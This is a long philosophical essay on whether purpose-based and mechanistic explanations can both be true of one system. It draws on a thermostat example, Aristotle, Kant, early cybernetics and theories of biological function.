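# Whether purpose and mechanism can both explain the same system

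## What the two kinds of explanation say

Teleological and mechanistic explanations both answer why something happened or why it is there. A teleological explanation cites the purpose of a thing or behaviour, which may be a goal, a function or an intention. A mechanistic explanation cites a system's parts, what they do and how they are organised, or the earlier states that produced the outcome. People explain animals, organs, machines and one another in both ways, often for the same event, and philosophers since Aristotle have disagreed about how the two are related.

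A household thermostat is a simple example. Older models contain a strip of two metals that bends as it cools, because one metal shrinks more than the other. Suppose the dial is set to 20 degrees and the room has cooled to 19. The strip bends until it touches a contact and closes a circuit, which starts the boiler. The radiators then warm the air, and the strip straightens and breaks the circuit. One explanation of why the heating came on describes this process without mentioning a goal. Another is that it came on to bring the room back to 20 degrees, which leaves out the metal strip. A repairman would want the first explanation and a puzzled house guest the second, but both explain the same event in the same device.

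### The form of each explanation

Philosophers of science proposed rival definitions of a mechanism for about a decade around 2000. Stuart Glennan and others then settled on a minimal one to capture what the rivals shared. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts "whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon". Organisation distinguishes a mechanism from a heap of parts, since the same strip, contact and wire would heat nothing if they were lying loose in a drawer.

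"Responsible for" can refer to two sorts of mechanistic explanation, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished. A constitutive explanation shows how the parts make up the behaviour of the whole, as when an engineer explains how a thermostat keeps a room warm. An etiological explanation traces the history that led to a particular event, such as the heating coming on at seven.

The second kind of explanation relies on laws. In *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology* (1926), the philosopher C. J. Ducasse wrote that to explain a fact is to propose another fact that would have been sufficient for it under an already known law. For example, that someone shook the tree explains why the apple fell, given that ripe apples fall from shaken trees. Ducasse insisted that the law must state a real connection. We can guess from an animal's cloven hoofs that it chews the cud, because the two features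 go together, but the cud-chewing does not explain the hoofs. Putting an event into a class of similar events does not explain it either. The fact that people who take opium always fall asleep does not explain why a particular man fell asleep after taking it.

A teleological explanation has a different form: X occurred, or is there, because X tends to bring about Y. Someone who gives such an explanation in earnest claims more than that X leads to Y or that Y depends on X. The heating also leads to a larger gas bill, but nobody supposes that it came on for the sake of the bill. A plant needs moisture to live, but its survival next week does not explain why the soil is moist today. Ducasse thought that when people see that a valued result could not have occurred without some condition, they are persistently tempted to think that the condition arose for the sake of the result.

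### Three things that "purpose" covers

Different kinds of purpose make that "on account of" true in different ways. The most familiar kind is an agent's intention. According to Ducasse, an act is purposive when the agent desires a result, believes the act will produce it, and acts because of that desire and belief together. A prospector's digging for gold is purposive even if he finds none.

A part of a system can also have a function. The heart's function is to pump blood, and we can say this without assuming that the heart wants to. Functions differ from accidental benefits. Noses hold up spectacles, but that is not their function. Most philosophers who write on the subject also want to allow that a part can fail at its function, so a diseased heart that pumps blood badly still has the function of pumping it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996)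 lists both points among the usual demands on a theory of functions. Many such theories use natural selection to meet them.

A whole system can also be directed towards an outcome. A warm-blooded animal, for example, keeps its temperature nearly constant in snow and sunshine without a plan. This is goal-directed behaviour, which tends to reach a certain outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. It is disputed what else is required for behaviour to count as goal-directed.

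One of the three can be present without the others. A doorstop has a function but corrects no disturbances. A squirrel's hoarding tends towards a full winter store, but as Ducasse remarked, hardly anyone would assert that the squirrel believes it will otherwise starve. The thermostat involves all three, which is one reason arguments about it keep returning to the same points. The resident intends to be warm, the strip has the function of closing the circuit when the room is cold, and the arrangement of thermostat, boiler and room tends towards 20 degrees.

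Ducasse discussed a device much like the thermostat, a water tank with a float valve. When someone draws off water, the float sinks and opens the intake, so the disturbance itself restores the old level. He called the process "automatic, but none the less purely mechanical", and held that people call the restored level an "end" only because they read their own interest into it. In 1943 Norbert Wiener and colleagues, founders of the study of control in animals and machines, took the opposite view. They proposed that goal-directed behaviour is the same thing as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. In negative feedback, the measured gap between the present state and a target drives action that shrinks the gap. Much of this disagreement is about the word "purpose". Ducasse used it only for intention, which a tank plainly lacks. His argument doesn't settle whether the tank's direction towards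 a water level, in the third sense, can explain anything.

### Aristotle, the new physics and Kant

Aristotle counted a thing's end, or purpose, among its causes, along with its form, the antecedents that necessitate it and whatever started the change. Later writers call the end the final cause. Aristotle's example in *Posterior Analytics* is a walk that a person takes after supper for the sake of health. He says that walking keeps food from rising to the mouth of the stomach, which is part of being healthy, so describing what walking does to the body connects the walk to its purpose.

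In the same chapter Aristotle asked whether one thing can have both kinds of explanation, and he answered that it can. Light shines through a lantern because its fine particles must pass through the larger pores of the casing, and also to keep people from stumbling. In the *Physics*, he explained how the two fit together. A saw must be made of iron if it is to cut, so the necessity is conditional on its purpose. The purpose determines what the material has to be, and that material then behaves as it must. Aristotle extended this account from manufactured objects such as lanterns and saws to plants and animals, whose purposes he located in their own natures rather than in a craftsman's plan.

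Seventeenth-century natural philosophers, among them Descartes, Gassendi and Boyle, set out to explain change in matter by motion and contact alone, largely in reaction to Aristotelian forms and ends. Final causes, or purposes, dropped out of physics. Francis Bacon complained that final causes had distracted inquirers from the search for physical ones, and Descartes held that human beings could not presume to know God's purposes. These are reasons for physicists to stop looking for purposes, but they do not show that things lack them. Boyle still defended teleological explanations of living bodies and thought them compatible with mechanical ones.

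By the late eighteenth century, physicists explained things without referring to purposes, but students of organisms could not describe an eye or a leaf without them. In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant expressed this conflict as two maxims for the investigator. The first is that we must judge the production of all material things to be possible by mechanical laws alone. The second is that we cannot judge some products of nature this way and must think of them in terms of final causes. If we treat the maxims as claims about things themselves, they contradict each other, because the first implies that mechanical laws alone can produce everything in nature and the second implies that they cannot. Kant called such an apparent conflict of principles an antinomy.

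Kant avoided the conflict by treating both principles as maxims that guide inquiry, not as claims about how things are. In his terms, they are regulative rather than constitutive. An investigator who follows the first maxim must push mechanical explanation as far as it will go, but she does not thereby assert that nothing else is at work. If she finds that mechanical laws never account for what is special about an organism, she may reflect on it as if it had a purpose while still looking for mechanical explanations. Kant left undecided whether mechanism and purpose have a common root in nature, because he thought human reason could not find out.

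The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* reports that scholars still disagree about how Kant's solution is meant to work, and even about what he meant by "mechanism". If he meant causation in general, he was treating as a mere guide a principle he claimed elsewhere to have proved. Peter McLaughlin therefore takes him to mean only the determination of a whole by its parts, which is close to the sense of mechanistic explanation above.

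Kant also thought it absurd to hope that another Newton would explain a blade of grass without appealing to any intention. Darwin's theory of natural selection, published in 1859, explained adaptation without a designer, which weakened the case that biologists must think in terms of purposes. It did not affect the logical point that two rules can both be worth following even when the corresponding statements could not both be true.

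### A cause that has not happened yet

Aristotle noted that in explanations by an end, the end "comes last in time". This is a problem for anyone who thinks causes come before their effects, though it did not trouble Aristotle, who did not think of the end as setting the process in motion. At seven o'clock the room is at 19 degrees, and the warm room that supposedly explains the heating will not exist for another half hour. Ducasse asked how a fact that has not yet occurred could cause one that already has.

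Worse, the end may never arrive. If someone has left a window open on a freezing night, the boiler may run until morning without getting the room above 17 degrees. The heating still came on to bring the room to 20, and that explanation seems as good as it was the night before. Yet the room never reached 20, so its being at 20 can't have caused the heating to come on. Allowing causes to work backwards in time doesn't solve this problem, because even a backwards cause has to exist at some time.

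In 1988 the biologist Ernst Mayr listed four reasons why teleological notions remained suspect in biology: they imply a special life force, involve backwards causation, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attribute a mind to things that have none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his list, the conflict with mechanistic explanation follows from the first two. A teleological explanation that involves neither would therefore also avoid that conflict.

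The usual remedy is to replace the future result with something that already exists. This is easy for intentions, because the prospector's present desire for gold and his belief about where it lies make him dig whether or not there is any gold. Many accounts explain functions by appeal to the past, for example that hearts are there now because earlier hearts pumped blood. For the thermostat, one can point to the position of the dial and the present gap between 19 and 20. The remedy works, but once a desire, a history or a dial setting is the cause, one may wonder whether the goal still explains the event or whether earlier states explain it instead.

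### What "both are correct" can mean

Someone who says both explanations of the heating are correct might be making only the weak claim that they are consistent. Suppose a repairman had closed the circuit at seven with a test button to check the wiring. Then "the heating came on because current reached the boiler" would be true and "it came on to warm the room" would be false, but the two sentences would not contradict each other.

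A stronger claim is that both explanations are true. This is still easy to accept, because partial explanations of one event can be true together. For example, a gas leak and a spark can each explain part of why a house blew up.

Saying that both explanations are complete is a much stronger claim, if a complete explanation leaves out nothing the event needed in order to occur. The strip, the current and the boiler appear to be enough to start the heating, so it is unclear what the goal contributes. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into the principle of explanatory exclusion, under which no event has more than one complete and independent explanation.

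Finally, the claim may be that we lose some understanding if we drop either explanation. A person can hold this and still think the mechanistic explanation is complete. Someone might read a record of every movement of metal and water on one evening and still miss that, after a different draught, the boiler would have run differently to make up the lost heat. The claim also depends on whose understanding is meant. Kant argued that beings with a human kind of intellect cannot make sense of organisms without the idea of purpose, but he allowed that a different kind of intellect might manage without it.

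### Four positions

On the first view, the two explanations are rivals, and evidence should decide between them. Ducasse wrote that a teleological explanation must compete with mechanical ones on the usual grounds, such as prior probability and simplicity. He told of a pious man who visited a hospital ward, noticed that all the soldiers there had wounds in non-vital organs, and saw this as God's mercy. The soldiers wounded in vital organs had died. In this case the mechanical explanation defeats the teleological one, because the pattern is fully explained by which soldiers survived to reach the ward. The biologist Michael Ghiselin held a similar view of evolution and credited Darwin with "getting rid of teleology".

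Reductionists hold that a true teleological explanation is a mechanistic explanation in different words. Wiener and colleagues proposed this for feedback. Ducasse allowed it for intentions as well. He argued that even if belief and desire turn out to be special kinds of neural mechanism, an act that they cause is still purposive, so mechanism and teleology are "not logically incompatible". Ducasse appears under both headings because the two kinds of explanation compete in some cases but not in others. If a tree shook, a boy and the wind are rival explanations, but the boy's wish for an apple and the state of his nerves need not be rival explanations of why his arm moved, if the wish is a state of his nerves. On the reductionist view, both explanations can be complete because they are the same explanation.

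Defenders of complementarity hold that explanations by purpose and by mechanism are both true, that neither can replace the other, and that understanding a system requires both. Aristotle's lantern and Boyle's defence of purposes in living bodies are examples of this view. Defenders can disagree about whether each explanation is also complete, and those who think it is need to answer Kim's objection.

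According to the last position, talk of goals is a convenient way to describe a pattern in behaviour, often briefly and well, but only mechanisms explain that behaviour. The biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined the word "teleonomic" in 1958 for goal-directed systems in biology, hoping to keep the description without Aristotle's final causes. Some philosophers have since held that the task of science is to explain such behaviour, and that calling it goal-directed explains nothing. For them, "the heating came on to bring the room to 20 degrees" usefully summarises what the thermostat regularly does, but anyone who wants to know why it does so has to examine its mechanism.

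## How feedback produces goal-seeking behaviour

Steam engines had governors and houses had thermostats long before anyone based a general theory on them. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the theory to war work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, he and Bigelow then applied the idea to machines, animals and people.

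### The 1943 classification

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying objects by looking at what acts on them and what they change in their surroundings, while ignoring their internal structure. A torpedo and a cat can therefore belong to the same class, even though they have little in common inside.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behaviour in several steps. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone's behaviour is passive. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal, which the paper defines as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. The paper calls a torpedo that steers towards its target intrinsically purposeful. A clock does not qualify, because its hands do not move towards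 any final condition, even though it serves its owner's purpose. A gun does not qualify either, because it can be fired at random.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" next classifies behaviour by whether signals from the goal correct it while it is going on. Behaviour corrected in this way is under negative feedback, and the paper calls only this behaviour teleological. Some feedback behaviour is also predictive. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to.

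"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also describes purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake striking at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, reconciles the two statements by arguing that every purposeful act needs a signal from the goal to start it, but only some acts are also corrected by signals along the way. On this reading, the earlier paper equates feedback control with what it calls teleological behaviour, and purposeful behaviour is a wider class.

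Rosenblueth and colleagues thought teleology had fallen into disrepute chiefly because people defined it to imply a cause that comes after its effect. Feedback needs no such cause. A torpedo steered by feedback turns left because its present course is off to the right, and it would turn left even if it were going to run out of fuel before it hit anything. Rosenblueth and colleagues put the point somewhat differently, writing that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality", which Nahas finds odd. He prefers the reading that purpose belongs to the study of a system from outside and causation to the study of its workings, so that looking for a backward cause confuses the two.

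### A thermostat in numbers

A small calculation shows how a present gap can do the work that seemed to need a future cause. An ordinary thermostat switches the boiler fully on or off, but the arithmetic is easier for one that varies the heat in proportion to the gap. Suppose that, while the room is below the set point, its temperature T changes each hour at the rate

0.1 × (outside temperature − T) + 0.9 × (set point − T).

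The first term is the heat that leaks through the walls and the second is the heat from the heater. The room settles where the two cancel out, at 0.1 × outside temperature + 0.9 × set point. With the set point at 20 degrees and an outside temperature of 10, the room settles at 19. At that temperature it loses 0.9 degrees an hour through the walls, and the heater adds 0.9 degrees an hour because the room is one degree below the set point.

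If the temperature outside falls from 10 degrees to 0, the room settles at 18. It is now two degrees below the target instead of one, so the heater gives twice as much heat without anyone adjusting it. A heater with a fixed output of 0.9 degrees an hour also holds the room at 19 when it is 10 degrees outside, so on such a day we could not tell the two rooms apart by their temperature. When it is 0 outside, however, the room with the fixed heater falls to 9.

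The target of 20 affects the heater only through the position of the dial, so the heater works the same way when an open window keeps the room from reaching 20. If the leak grows from 0.1 to 0.6, the room settles at 16 and the heater produces four times as much heat as it did at 19.

The equation and the sentence "It keeps the room near 20" are both true of this room with the window shut. We can use the equation to predict that the room will settle at 19 on one day and 18 on another. We can also predict how fast it will warm. When it is 10 degrees outside, a room that starts at 15 will be at about 17.5 an hour later. The sentence gives none of these figures, and anyone who took it to mean exactly 20 would be wrong.

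But someone who has never heard of the two coefficients can use the sentence to predict that a frost will barely cool the room, that the heater will work harder during it, and that turning the dial up will warm the room. Turning it to 22 when it is 10 degrees outside brings the room to 20.8. These predictions would still hold if an electric heater replaced the gas boiler, although the coefficients might change. The sentence saves little effort for a device this simple, so the thermostat is a borderline case for anyone who wants to choose between explanations by how much effort they save.

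Given the dial setting and the usual range of weather, the equation describing the device implies that it will keep the room near 20 degrees. We can't work back from that result to the equation, because many different devices would keep a room near 20 degrees. A system can therefore seek a goal, in the sense of correcting its departures from it, through mechanical causes alone. This doesn't settle whether saying that the device keeps the room near 20 degrees explains anything once we have the equation.

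Knowing the mechanism also helps when the behaviour goes wrong. Rosenblueth and colleagues imagined a machine that steers towards a moving light and overshoots. If it points 4 degrees to the left of the light and each correction is two and a half times the error, it will next point 6 degrees to the right, then 9 to the left, and so on until it loses the light. They compared this with what happens in patients who have disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient can hold still, but when he lifts a glass of water his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth. His wish to drink explains why he reaches for the glass, but it doesn't explain why he spills the water.

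### Taylor's objections and the reply

Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought the 1943 definitions were far too broad. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Taylor pointed out that a still object then behaves whenever the things around it move. He also took "correlation", in their definition of a goal, to mean only that two things are mutually related in some way. If that is all a goal requires, it is hard to think of a process that does not end in one. Tugby (2024), in *Teleology*, credits Taylor with the example that has caused the most difficulty for such theories, a pendulum that returns to rest after a disturbance.

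Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly relying on human purposes. For example, a heating system produces both warmth and a gas bill, and we may call warmth its goal only because that is what people want from it.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year and conceded very little about the breadth of their definition. They were willing to count a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as purposeful. Nahas notes that this meant revising their own classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, since a compass needle does not supply the energy that turns it. Rosenblueth and Wiener also denied that a machine's goal is whatever its designer had in mind, because a complex weapon might pursue targets that nobody meant it to hit.

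They also made an argument from parity, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. In their example, a driver follows a man along a road in a car in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls replaced the driver. The argument is persuasive if purpose is a feature of behaviour, but Taylor denied that it is. Like Ducasse, he held that acting for a purpose requires a desire and a belief, and the car's movements do not show whether anything in it has either.

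Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that the critics in the dispute had mostly attacked the word "teleological" and the method of studying systems only from the outside. Both sides accepted the idea of feedback more or less on intuition. This was a gap, because we cannot always see feedback from the outside. A compass needle and a motor with a heading sensor may both swing back to north, but only the motor corrects a measured error.

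### Goals that do not exist

According to Tugby, another objection comes from Taylor's second contribution to the exchange. People sometimes search for things that do not exist, as a prospector does when he looks for gold in a valley that has never held any. If goal-directed behaviour depends on signals from the goal, his search is not goal-directed, because there is no gold to send signals.

This is harder to deal with than the open window. With the window open, the room never gets warm, but the device can still measure its actual temperature. The object the prospector is looking for doesn't exist, and we can't tell from his behaviour alone whether he is after gold, silver or solitude. Tugby gives the example of a baby who cries at night while his parents sleep through it. The baby could be crying for milk, play or a cuddle, and since he gets none of them, we can't tell from the outcome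 which he wanted.

One reply defines a goal by what the system would have done if conditions had been different. The philosopher Israel Scheffler described a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. The dog never gets out, but perhaps leaving is its goal because it would have left if the door had opened. Lowell Nissen objected that what an animal would do can differ from its goal. In Tugby's version of the objection, the dog might feel the bitter cold outside and decide to stay. Adding the condition that the dog's goal does not change would use the idea of a goal to define a goal.

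Frederick Adams proposed instead that the system compares its present state with an internal representation of the goal. In a thermostat, the representation would be the position of the dial. Critics reply that a dial represents a temperature only metaphorically, because nothing in a thermostat resembles a mind.

For the thermostat, I think, we can do without the word "representation".

The dial's position sets the temperature at which the heater stops, and we can use the equation to predict how the room's temperature would change if someone shut the window. Neither fact presupposes a goal. Nobody has a comparable equation for the dog or the prospector. A thought about gold presumably directs the prospector's search, and feedback does not explain how a thought can be about something that isn't there.

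### Persistence, plasticity and the pendulum

Between 1950 and the 1970s, Gerd Sommerhoff, R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel developed two tests to describe goal-directed behaviour more exactly. Behaviour is plastic if it can reach the goal from different starting positions or by different paths. It is persistent if it adjusts when something would otherwise push the system off course. Nagel's favourite example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it at rates that change with the concentration.

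An experimenter can apply both tests without opening the system up, and they partly answer Taylor's question about the gas bill. If we open a window, the heater works harder and replaces some of the lost heat. If the price of gas falls, the heater does not burn more gas to keep the bill up. The tests are less useful for finding the exact goal. Someone who recorded only the temperature at which the room settles would get 19 degrees one day and 18 another. To learn that the goal is 20, they would have to find the temperature at which the heater stops.

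Unfortunately, the pendulum also passes the test. It comes to rest at the same point from either side and after any gust of wind, and a marble in a bowl does much the same. The room passes even without its heater. Its temperature T then changes at the rate 0.1 × (outside temperature − T), which has the same form as the heater's term. The room drifts to the outside temperature from any starting temperature, and if we warm it with a candle for an hour, it drifts back.

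We could accept all this and say that goal-directedness comes in degrees. A marble returns to the bottom of a bowl only if it stays inside the bowl, whereas a homing missile can correct for a wide range of disturbances. Tugby thinks this option deserves more attention. Nagel rejected it because the label would then apply to nearly every process and distinguish nothing. His objection seems too quick, since nearly everything has a temperature and we still find it useful to say that some things are hotter than others.

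Nagel preferred to add the condition that the variables controlling the system must be independent of one another, apart from the connections the system itself sets up. He illustrated it with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that controls the steam supply to an engine. If we unhook the governor, any engine speed can go with any spread of the arms. Likewise, if we disconnect the thermostat, any heat output can go with any room temperature. The pendulum has no such connection to undo, because the laws of motion make the force pulling it back depend on how far it has swung.

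In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau found counterexamples to most of the possible versions of this condition. If the condition requires two independent variables, we can hang the pendulum from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If it requires two independent restoring forces, we can give the pendulum a steel bob and put a magnet underneath. A marble in a bowl meets Nagel's final version, which requires the system's own structure to bring about the balance between disturbance and correction, because the balance disappears if we smash the bowl. Complexity doesn't make a system goal-directed either. Bedau imagined a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, and it is no more goal-directed than a plain one.

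Bedau's examples count most against tests based on behaviour, which were his main target. Requiring an actual feedback loop, with one part that registers the error and another that acts on it, excludes the marble and the magnetic pendulum. Bedau held that similar conclusions apply to such internal requirements, but he did not work them out there. However, we have to look at the mechanism to apply this test, and Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to identify purpose from the outside.

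Bedau argued that the pendulum's return to rest is not goal-directed because it benefits no one. He imagined a creature that keeps its balance with an organ that works like a marble in a bowl. The marble rolls as before, but its rolling now benefits the creature, and Bedau concluded that it is part of a goal-directed system. He claimed only that value is necessary for goal-directedness, and allowed that this condition may be met if someone believed or intended that the system would be of value.

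The example shows that benefit can give the marble a function, but it is less clear that benefit makes the marble's own motion goal-directed. The stray weapon is also awkward for Bedau. If it follows its victims round corners, it seems to be directed at them, even though nobody intended it to hit them and nobody benefits when it does. One could reply that the weapon was at least built to be useful, but that would not explain why it is directed at these targets.

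Nahas makes a related complaint on behalf of twentieth-century critics, among them Hans Jonas and Georges Canguilhem, who argued that a goal has to be somebody's goal and that a theory of feedback leaves out the agent whose goal it is. The complaint concerns where the heater's target of 20 comes from and why missing it counts as a failure. It does not affect the account of how the heater holds a room near 20. In a house, the resident who turned the dial explains both the target and the failure. For the temperature of a mammal's blood, which nobody set, many philosophers and biologists look to natural selection for the explanation.

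## How selection gives parts a function

Biologists say that hearts are there to pump blood, although nobody designed them. Natural selection justifies this claim because hearts exist today as a result of earlier hearts having pumped blood.

### How an effect can explain its cause

Organisms vary in ways that their offspring inherit. Some variations affect their carriers in ways that cause them to leave more offspring than others do. These variations then become more common and persist in later generations.

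Ayala (1970), in *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology*, described a strain of gut bacteria that cannot grow without the amino acid histidine. A few cells in a culture multiply to two or three billion within hours. About one in a hundred million becomes resistant to the antibiotic streptomycin by mutation, so twenty to thirty are resistant. If an experimenter adds streptomycin, only these cells survive, and a few hours later they have several billion descendants. The experimenter then moves the descendants to a plate with streptomycin but no histidine. About four in a hundred million have a mutation that lets them grow without histidine, so roughly a hundred start new colonies.

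The cells in the colonies have both mutations. The chance that a given cell acquires both without selection is about four in ten million billion. On these figures, only about one culture in a million would contain such a cell without the antibiotic.

None of these steps depends on the future. The resistant cells were resistant before the experimenter added streptomycin, and Ayala stressed that mutations occur whether or not an organism needs them. The survivors divided because they were alive and had food, not because they were going to need a second mutation. The experimenter planned the sequence, but the bacteria would have changed in the same way if the antibiotic had come from a neighbouring microbe. Ayala also pointed out that a population adapts to the conditions it lives in, not to future conditions, and that most past species died out.

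We can therefore say that resistance is present in the later cells because it protects against streptomycin, as long as we mean that it protected their ancestors.

### Three accounts of what the heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Nearly everyone agrees that pumping is its function and the noise is not, so a theory of functions should explain the difference.

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Y if X is there because it does Y and Y is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright's article with redirecting the whole debate and describes much of the later work as a refinement of its proposal.

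Ruth Millikan's 1984 version ties functions to a history of copying. A heart has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts whose pumping helped their owners reproduce, which produced more hearts. Those ancestral hearts also thumped, but thumping is not a function of the heart, because a silent pump would have spread just as well. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping because its ancestors pumped, so the account can explain why it counts as failing.

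An organ can remain after it has lost the effect it was selected for. Ayala gave the human appendix as an example, saying that it remains because it was once useful. He counted a feature as teleological only if it is useful to the organism and that usefulness explains why it is there. This rule excludes the appendix, as he described it, and, like Bedau's rule, it excludes the pendulum. To exclude the appendix, a purely historical account also needs a rule about how recent the selection must be.

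Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, held that we cite a part's function to explain how a larger system does something, and rejected the assumption that the function explains why the part is there. An assembly line can produce a car because each worker can do a simpler task and the tasks are organised in the right order. A worker's function on the line is whichever of his abilities we mention in that explanation. Similarly, the heart functions as a pump in an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste.

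Cummins considered an explanation that would make noise the heart's function. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and the heartbeat gives the combined noise its throb. This explanation is true but hardly worth calling a functional analysis, because the parts sound much like the whole. An analysis is more interesting when the parts have simpler abilities than the whole, or abilities of a different kind, because more of the explanation then depends on how the parts are organised. Cummins accepted that having a function is therefore a matter of degree. He also allowed that the heart could function as a noise-maker in an explanation of some psychological capacity, for example if the thump calmed a sleeping infant.

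Cummins's account has two drawbacks. It requires that a part be able to perform its function, so a heart that has permanently stopped no longer has the function of pumping. It is also very permissive. A cardiologist can explain how a narrowed artery, a clot and a patch of oxygen-starved muscle together produce a heart attack, and on Cummins's account we have little reason to deny that the clot has a function in producing it.

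The third account bases functions on how a living system keeps itself going. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) defines functions as causal relations subject to "closure", meaning roughly that the parts depend on one another and together maintain the whole. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) describes a function as a trait's contribution to maintaining the organisation that in turn maintains the trait. The heart's noise maintains nothing, but its pumping supplies oxygen to the rest of the body and to the heart muscle, which would soon die without it. Mossio and colleagues argue that the organism's current organisation is enough to explain why the heart continues to exist and to set a standard that it can fail to meet.

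Reproduction is a hard case for this account. Cummins mentioned salmon that die when they reproduce, so their sex organs do not maintain the fish. A defender can reply that the organs maintain an organisation that continues from parent to offspring, but this makes it less clear which system the function belongs to. Justin Garson also objects that many simple non-living systems have closure.

### Whether selection explains why a part is there

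Cummins thought that Wright's kind of explanation misunderstood evolution. Many single-celled organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small sac that expels excess water. He argued that an individual has one because it inherited genes that specify it, whatever the sac does. If a mutation changed those genes, the organism's descendants would have a different structure, whether or not it helped them. Selection can remove a genetic plan from the population but cannot alter it. He concluded that selection explains why organisms with vacuoles still exist, but not why they have vacuoles.

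He is right about the individual. A particular bacterium is resistant to streptomycin because its parent was. But Ayala's example shows that removing some plans affects which plans arise later. Once the antibiotic had killed the other cells, the second mutation could occur in billions of resistant cells instead of twenty or thirty, which is why any cells had both mutations. Complex organs such as eyes needed many such steps, so selection helps to explain why eyes exist.

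Cummins also observed that some marine species have vacuoles although they have no excess water to expel. This would count against the historical account only if their ancestors had not used vacuoles to expel water either. If they descend from freshwater species, they may have inherited the vacuole from ancestors that needed it, as we inherited the appendix.

### Mayr's two questions

Ayala held that teleological explanations in biology are compatible with causal ones and indispensable. They are compatible because the end does not cause the part that serves it. His argument that they are indispensable is less straightforward, because he accepted Ernest Nagel's method of translating them. Nagel would translate "the function of gills is respiration" roughly as "fish respire in water that contains oxygen, they could not do so without gills, and therefore fish have gills." Ayala agreed that this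 leaves out nothing the original explicitly asserted. But he thought the original also implied that gills came to exist because they serve for respiration, and that biologists need teleological language to answer "What for?"

Nagel's translation does leave this out. As Cummins pointed out, we can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. The missing historical fact is that earlier fish with better gills took in more oxygen and therefore left more offspring. Adding this fact states in causal terms what Ayala thought the translation omitted. His argument shows that biologists need to ask "What for?", but not that the answer contains something a full causal history would leave out.

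Ernst Mayr's distinction between how any organ works and why it is there offers another way to reconcile the explanations. Biologists call the answers proximate and ultimate explanations. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of worker honeybees that eat eggs laid by other workers. The proximate explanation cites the bee's hormones and its simple nervous system. The ultimate explanation is that the habit evolved because it leads the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. We can say that the bee "wants" this only as a metaphor for the ultimate explanation, and it would be a mistake to treat that want as the cause of the bee's movements.

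Explaining a heartbeat by an electrical signal in the muscle is compatible with saying that ancestral hearts helped their owners survive. The two explanations answer different questions, although we cannot explain how hearts helped survival without some account of how they work. Cummins argued that we have to know what a structure enables an organism to do before we can say how it helps the organism survive.

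But "Why are there hearts?" also has two answers. One is that they pump blood, and the other is that a long history of mutations, births and deaths produced them. These answer the same question, so Mayr's distinction does not explain why they are compatible. They are compatible because the first is a very short summary of part of the second. This supports the reductionist's view of functions more than the view that purpose and mechanism are independent.

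Two answers to the same question can also conflict. An ant infected with the liver fluke, a parasite, climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there, where a grazing sheep may eat it. The fluke causes the climbing, and it needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. The explanation that ants evolved this habit because it helped them also says what the behaviour is for, but it is wrong. Mayr's distinction also doesn't help when a purpose and a mechanism are each supposed to explain fully why one event occurred, which is the case Kim's exclusion principle addresses.

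### A heart without a history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical copy of him. The copy's heart pumps as well as Davidson's, but the copy has no ancestors, so on the historical account its heart does not have the function of pumping. This seems absurd to many people. On Cummins's account, the heart has that function from the start because it can pump. On the organisational account, it has the function once its pumping helps to keep the body, and therefore the heart, alive.

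Millikan accepted that a duplicate's organs would have no functions. She was offering a theory of what functions are, much as chemists have a theory of what water is, and such a theory can give us reason to reject our reaction to an invented case. A less demanding reply is to take "What is this heart for?" to mean "Why is this heart there?" For the copy, the answer is that lightning struck a tree. Cummins described a stone that had fallen by chance onto an old mosaic and that local people had used as a sundial for centuries. He was willing to say that the stone's function is to tell the time, but it is not there because it tells the time. Similarly, we can say that the copy's heart has the function of pumping blood, although it is not there because it pumps blood. The objection shows that people use "function" in more than one sense, but the historical account could still be right about why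 ordinary hearts exist.

The same problem comes up in more ordinary cases. In Ayala's culture, resistance had not yet protected any cell when the streptomycin arrived. On the historical account, it therefore had no function in the cells it first saved and acquired one only in their descendants. A biologist can accept this when explaining why the population is resistant, but Cummins's account is more useful to a doctor who wants to know how those first cells survived the drug.

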